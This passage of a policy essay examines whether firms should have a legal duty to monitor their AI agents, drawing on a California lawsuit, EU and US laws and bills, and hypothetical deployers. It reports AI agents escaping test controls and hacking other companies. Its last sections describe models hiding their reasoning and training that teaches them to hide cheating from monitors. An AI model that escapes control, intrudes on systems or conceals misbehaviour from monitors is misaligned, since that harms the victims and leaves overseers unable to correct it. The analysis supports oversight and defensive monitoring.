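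California is now applying this kind of law to an AI company's monitoring. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would need to establish whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, but the state does not because poor monitoring is itself part of its case.

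The complaint also accuses OpenAI of deception for allegedly assuring the public that its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. A firm can avoid that kind of claim by making no such promises. If the hotel group advertised that it monitored its agent around the clock, the advertisement would be false because nobody reads the mailbox. The furniture shop has never mentioned monitoring to its customers.

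*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman says that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. The state could not have cited this number of incidents if OpenAI had never looked for them.

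California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every wrongful charge as a violation, a firm that overcharged five customers would owe up to $12,500, and the collection firm would owe up to $7.5 million for 3,000 debtors.

### Directors and officers

An oversight claim would be weak against the furniture shop's directors, because an agent that handles returns is not central to selling furniture. They may not even know it exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports, as an impression rather than a survey finding, that most organisations now have unapproved agents in use and that directors are frequently unaware of them. If that is right, many boards have no reporting on agents because nobody has told them about the agents. Delaware courts would have trouble calling that lack of reporting bad faith.

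The collection firm's board has less of an excuse, because the firm's whole business is collecting debts lawfully. If the directors had no way of learning about wrongful demands, they would resemble Blue Bell's directors. The director of operations is even more exposed to liability, since the problem was in his own area and he kept word of it from going further. The shareholders would have to show that he acted in bad faith, and his order is good evidence of that.

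The hotel group's directors could point to the monitoring tool as a reporting system, and the shareholders would then have to prove that the directors knew nobody was using it. It would be hard to argue that the clinic's directors made no attempt at oversight, because the clinic's staff take samples and investigate complaints.

### Deleting records and never making them

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit it was in or should have expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost the information irreplaceably. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

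The best-known example is Google's internal chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. When the game developer Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google left each employee to decide which chats to keep. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation. He let the jury infer that the missing messages would have been unfavourable to Google, and Google lost the case. In the government's separate suit over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his decision on liability.

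The rule does not require anyone to create records. The furniture shop has never saved a transcript or expected a lawsuit, so it has not broken the rule. The collection firm is harder to classify. It must keep the old transcripts if the debtors' complaints gave it reason to expect a suit. Its lawyers could argue that it never made transcripts of later calls, but the agent has to process each call as text, which exists for at least a few minutes before the software discards it. This makes the later calls more like Google's vanishing chats than an unrecorded conversation between two people.

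A federal court in Los Angeles considered a similar argument in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007). TorrentSpy, a site that film studios accused of helping people find pirated films, did not log its users' requests, but the data passed briefly through its server's memory. The court ordered the site to start preserving the data but did not punish it for failing to do so earlier. By that reasoning, a debtor who sued the collection firm could ask the judge to order it to switch logging back on, but the records of calls made before the suit would probably be lost for good.

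An opponent can remove any doubt about when the duty to preserve records begins by sending a letter. In August, attorneys general warned OpenAI in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it could face sanctions if they sued and it had not preserved its records. The letter covered records of concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, including human monitoring. Those records would show whether somebody had proposed a check and a manager had refused it.

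The clinic may keep deleting ordinary transcripts after 14 days unless another law requires it to retain them. Protecting patients' privacy is a good reason to delete them, and EU law also forbids firms to keep personal data longer than they need it. But when a patient threatens to sue, the clinic must stop deleting anything relevant. If the patient complains only after the transcript has been deleted, Rule 37(e) would not apply, because the clinic deleted it under a routine policy before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

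## Proposals to make monitoring a duty

Under existing law, a firm's failure to monitor its AI agent usually matters only after the agent has harmed somebody and the harm has been discovered. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed or proposed several measures that could change this. The measures differ in what makes a firm liable, how they treat a firm that never monitored its agent, and whether monitoring improves a firm's legal position. Most of them would not have required the operations director of the collection firm to keep his transcripts.

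### Six months of logs

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, comes closest to a general duty to monitor. A deployer must put competent people in charge of the system, monitor it according to the developer's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also report a serious incident as soon as it identifies one.

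A deployer breaches these duties simply by failing to monitor, so a regulator does not have to show that anyone was harmed or suspected a problem. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for a small firm, whichever is lower). Monitoring brings a modest benefit, because authorities setting a fine must consider whether the firm was negligent and whether it reported the breach itself.

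The duty to monitor also makes the duty to report incidents effective, because a reporting duty alone favours firms that never identify any incidents.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces, so it would cover the New York employers' software and Rite Aid's cameras. The list does not include collecting debts, handling returns or billing hotel guests, so Article 26 would probably not require any of the four hypothetical firms to keep logs of an agent that charges customers' cards in Europe.

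Even firms with high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Evidence that a manufacturer does not produce

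The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers must pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. An injured person first has to offer enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

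This rule doesn't penalise a manufacturer for logs it never made, because it has to disclose only evidence that it has. Two other rules partly cover this case. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, which can include a requirement to record its own operation. It must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer also can't defend itself by saying that it never tested the product, because the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what science could have discovered at the time, not on what the firm knew.

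The directive would do little to hold the four firms liable. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to a wrongful charge. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law on fault, which would have let a court presume that a deployer of a high-risk system was careless if the deployer disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve its logs. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

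### Texas and Colorado

Texas chose a much higher threshold. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to, for example, unlawfully discriminate or encourage people to harm themselves. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. An employer that never tests its hiring software for bias can hardly intend that bias, so it is fairly safe under this law.

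The Texas law does give firms some reason to monitor, because a firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback from others, or an internal review while following a recognised risk framework. But the defence fits awkwardly with the rest of the law, under which discrimination is a violation only if the firm intended it, and a firm doesn't need a test to discover its own intent. The defence probably matters most when one employee sets up a system for an illegal purpose and the company discovers it later. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, can also demand a description of how a firm monitors a system after deployment. A firm that doesn't monitor would have to admit it, although that alone would not be a violation.

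Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to imposing a duty to monitor. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system every year. It also offered a defence to firms that found and fixed violations. The legislature delayed the law to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law mainly requires firms to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results. Firms must still keep compliance records, but the new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments, the parts that would have made deployers look for problems they did not already know about.

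### Hacking without a hacker

In Congress, the break-ins by AI agents have made hacking the most urgent subject. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access to a computer without permission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. One provision covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they gained access intentionally.

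Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to present law for a charge. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A firm that does not know what its agent is doing can hardly know those facts. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked another could plausibly say it did not know that agents could do this. After several incidents, he thinks, another one looks knowing. His argument seems better suited to recklessness, because a firm can learn from earlier incidents that agents sometimes hack, but not that its own agent is inside a particular company's servers.

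Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to fill this gap. It would amend the hacking law to make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, with different standards of fault. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of those standards. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, which is essentially a negligence standard. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage.

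The second standard is puzzling as reported, because recklessness is a state of mind, and the law cannot assess an agent's state of mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan a little differently, as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. Together, the reports suggest that an operator would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, while a developer could be liable for carelessness.

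That difference matters for a firm that does not monitor its AI. A developer could not escape liability by leaving its model untested, because a court could find that it should have known what the model could do. Testing would add little to its legal risk and might supply the safeguards it needs. An operator would have less reason to monitor its agent. It would be reckless if it read logs showing the agent probing other companies' networks and let it continue, but probably not if it had never thought about the danger. The bill would cover an operator that suspected the danger and turned off its logs, but the present rules on recklessness would too if they applied to hacking by agents.

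### Bills on product liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate with the Democrat Dick Durbin, covers a wider range of harm, including financial loss. It would let injured people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It defines design to include testing, auditing and "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer that skipped its tests could therefore be liable for careless design. Careful testing would help its defence, except against a claim that the product was defective, which does not depend on how careful the developer was.

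Deployers would face much less liability. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer was a party to the case. The collection firm used its agent for the purpose the vendor intended, and asking the vendor to stop saving transcripts did not change what the product did. If the vendor could pay, the court would probably dismiss the firm from a suit under the Act, although debt-collection law would still apply to it. The bill would thus make developers responsible even though they may never see the transcripts, and largely relieve the deployers who decide whether to keep them.

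Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the bill, together with another of Hawley's, would set back American AI and the economy. A deployer might still welcome the bill, since it would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Rite Aid's first vendor, for example, had disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people.

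In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer's liability would then not depend on what it knew or failed to check.

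| Measure | What triggers liability | A firm that did not look | Whether looking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer of a high-risk system fails to monitor it or keep logs | Liable for the omission | Yes, because it is the duty |
| EU product liability rules | A defective product injures someone or damages property or data | The manufacturer gains nothing by not testing | Yes, if the records disprove a defect |
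| Texas law | Intent to cause certain kinds of harm | Usually not liable | Yes, through a defence that few firms will need |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An agent hacks, and its operator or developer was sufficiently at fault | A developer can be liable; an operator often cannot | More for developers than for operators |
| AI LEAD Act | A badly designed or defective AI product causes harm | A developer can be liable; a deployer usually cannot | Yes, for a developer accused of carelessness |
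| CLAIM Act | A developer's agent causes harm | The developer is liable anyway | Only by preventing harm |

None of the three bills is law, and as far as their published terms show, none would create a separate duty for ordinary deployers to keep logs. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes a little closer. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for verifying an agent's identity and auditing its actions. But it leaves open who pays if, for example, a user asks for "a good hotel" and the agent books one far more expensive than the user expected.

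### Whether existing law is enough

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, opposes new laws for now. He would reconsider only if product liability and consumer-protection law proved insufficient, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson argues that a company that tells a tool to do something is responsible for what the tool does, and that describing software as if it were a person can help companies avoid blame. He has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face a de facto federal standard and will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

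That conclusion goes further than Ferguson did. No FTC rule requires such logs, and an agency that finds none must still show that the firm's practice was unfair or deceptive. It is still sound practical advice, because a firm without records will find it hard to show that it took reasonable care.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Their position has considerable merit. A general rule against carelessness does not go out of date when the technology changes, while a list of required logs might. The collection firm and the hotel group already risk liability under consumer-protection law. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops companies from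 defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that the law applies to companies that deploy AI as well as those that build it.

But the rule in Bessent's sentence is stricter than most existing law. Developers in the United States are often liable only if someone proves carelessness or a defect, and the gap between Bessent's rule and existing law is even wider for hacking. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

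Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee in September. He said the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He also told the senators that the FTC Act and ordinary injury law could apply to many of these cases, so he and Ferguson agree on more than their conclusions suggest. He sees the gap mainly in laws that require proof of intent.

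Existing law also gives outsiders few ways to learn that anything happened. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a report on the AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose only "critical safety incidents", such as those that kill or injure more than 50 people, cause $1 billion in damage or involve certain kinds of dangerous deception. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki and a coding platform in May. The company did not disclose this until outside researchers found out, and it was probably not required to. Without disclosure, laws that depend on lawsuits work poorly because nobody may know whom to sue.

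The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In September, AI executives signed a commitment that calls for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception, but only against companies that made the promise. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm. Neither step binds a hotel group or a debt collector that bought its agent from another company.

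### Strict liability instead of a duty to monitor

Supporters of strict liability give a different reason for not imposing a monitoring duty. If a firm pays for all the harm its agent does, it cannot save money by staying ignorant, and it can decide for itself whether a log, a spending limit or a simpler agent would prevent the most harm, whereas a regulator would have to guess. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law when an agent carries out the attack.

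Their argument is convincing for harm that people notice and can trace. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, investigators will look for the source and the hospital will know what it lost. The argument is much weaker for an agent that overcharges thousands of people $40 each, because, as the incentive model showed, liability encourages monitoring only if opponents can often prove what happened. Strict liability for the developer alone is also weak because, although the developer may be able to improve the model, the deployer decides what the agent may charge, sees the complaints and can often turn off the logs.

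Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares liability with two alternatives. One would give firms immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how they operate. The other would compensate victims from a fund regardless of fault. Immunity would reward monitoring, but it would leave an injured person with nothing if the audit was poor. A fund would help people who cannot prove fault, but a firm that pays the same contribution whatever its agents do has no reason to monitor them. The fund could charge firms more for unmonitored agents, but someone would have to check which agents those were.

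### Privacy and employees

A duty to keep logs creates a new store of sensitive information. The clinic's transcripts contain patients' symptoms, and the collection firm's contain people's reasons for falling behind on their bills. Logs also record the employees who work with an agent. A manager could use them to rank receptionists by how quickly they answer alerts, or clerks by how often they overrule the software.

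These are good reasons to limit what a firm records and who may read it. An agent's actions usually matter more than the whole conversation. A record of the time, the account, the amount charged and the instruction the agent was following would reveal most wrongful charges without any medical details. The clinic could delete full transcripts after 14 days and keep this shorter record for six months. A law could also bar employers from using the logs to discipline staff except for deliberate misconduct. Article 26 makes some allowance for these concerns, since data-protection law can override the six-month minimum, and an employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system at work.

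Short records can miss wrongs that appear only in what an agent says. For example, an agent may threaten a debtor with prison without ever charging his card. Someone therefore has to read a sample of full transcripts before the firm deletes them. Privacy does not justify ignoring a complaint from the person whose privacy is at stake.

### Small deployers

Checking costs small firms more per run than large ones. A small firm learns about as much as a large one from a sample of 300 runs, which cost $1,000 in the earlier example. Spread over a year's runs, that is 20 cents each for a shop with 5,000 runs and a fiftieth of a cent each for a retailer with 5 million. A rule that requires every deployer to take its own sample would give large firms an advantage and might lead some small ones to give up useful agents.

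A vendor can spread this cost. If 100 furniture shops use the same agent with the same settings, the vendor can check one sample of 300 runs drawn from all of them, at $10 a shop. The sample would miss a problem at one shop, such as an out-of-date price list, so each shop would still have to compare some charges with its own invoices and deal with complaints. The vendor could also ship the software with logging on, so that the furniture shop would not have had to think of it. An exemption for every small firm would go too far, because a firm with five employees can run an agent that calls 50,000 people.

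### Compliance on paper

TD Bank had policies, software and a compliance officer, and the hotel group has a monitoring tool. A duty to monitor could produce many more firms like them, with certificates to show a regulator and alerts that nobody reads. The duty might make matters worse if a firm could use the certificate as a defence.

A regulator can reduce this risk by testing whether the monitoring works. For example, it could arrange ten wrongful charges to test accounts without warning the hotel group. A firm that catches half of its agent's errors would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times, so ten misses would be strong evidence that nobody is monitoring the agent. Regulators can also ask what happened to the last 50 alerts, which is harder to fake than a policy. New York's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that neither method works if the regulator rarely checks. If firms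 comply only on paper, that is a reason to have fewer requirements and more inspections. It is only a weak reason to have no duty, because firms would then not even have to produce the documents.

### Agents that monitors cannot follow

A more serious difficulty is that even honest monitoring may miss what a capable agent does. METR concluded in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models reveal less of their thinking and more often go undetected by some kinds of monitor. A furniture shop cannot be expected to solve a problem that specialists still have.

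Weak monitoring can also protect the firm. A manager who sees no alerts may sincerely believe that the agent is behaving well, and under the Model Penal Code, a person does not know a fact if he actually believes it does not exist. This manager may therefore have a better defence than one who never installed a monitor and worried about how the agent was behaving.

Penalties can also make the problem worse. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to argue that punishing an AI system in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating can favour systems that hide their cheating. A vendor that retrains its agent after every alert might therefore end up with an agent whose errors the monitor no longer detects. Hochberg recommends checking with a second monitor that the developer did not use in training, and reporting incidents, fixes and the results of these checks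 to an independent body. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, called for outside researchers to test models during development and for agents' written reasoning to remain readable. Another witness, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted developers to share their incident logs with third parties.

A simpler safeguard for most deployers is to check results against records that the agent cannot change. A clerk who compares 300 charges with bank statements and invoices does not need to understand the agent's reasoning or trust its account of what it did. Such checks would not stop an agent from breaking into another company. Developers of agents that could do that need better monitors and firm limits on what the agents can reach, because an alert may come too late.

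### What a workable duty would contain

A workable duty to monitor would depend on what an agent can do. The law should require little supervision of an agent that drafts emails for a person to send. The duty should cover agents that can, without a person's approval, take people's money, make important decisions about their jobs, credit or health, or change other people's computer systems. It would then apply to all four hypothetical firms, most of which fall outside the EU's list of high-risk uses.

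Vendors would supply these agents with logging switched on. Deployers would keep a short record of every significant action for six months, and could keep less only if they wrote down a good reason and found another way to detect mistakes. Before using an agent, and after any major change to it, they would test it or obtain a relevant test from the vendor. They would then check samples of its work against independent records, taking larger samples where errors could do more harm.

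Each deployer would also name someone with the authority to stop the agent. That person would have to investigate credible complaints, look for other people with the same problem and report serious incidents to a regulator. Two wrongful demands in a dozen transcripts would require a wider search, regardless of the director's view of recoveries.

The penalty for failing to monitor should not depend on proof of harm, since the missing records may be why nobody can prove it. It must be large enough that a firm does not gain by staying ignorant, and it should rise with the number of people the agent deals with. A firm that finds a fault, corrects it, reports it and repays its customers should receive a much smaller penalty for the fault than one that hides it. But customers should keep their right to compensation and their access to the records, so that the firm's reward for monitoring does not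 come at their expense.

Under such a duty, the furniture shop would have to check its invoices occasionally and use a vendor that leaves logging on. The hotel group would have to rank its alerts and assign someone to answer the serious ones. The clinic would change little, except that it would have to keep a short record of each action after deleting the transcript. The collection firm would be in breach from the day its director told the vendor to stop saving transcripts, even if every demand the agent made afterwards was correct.
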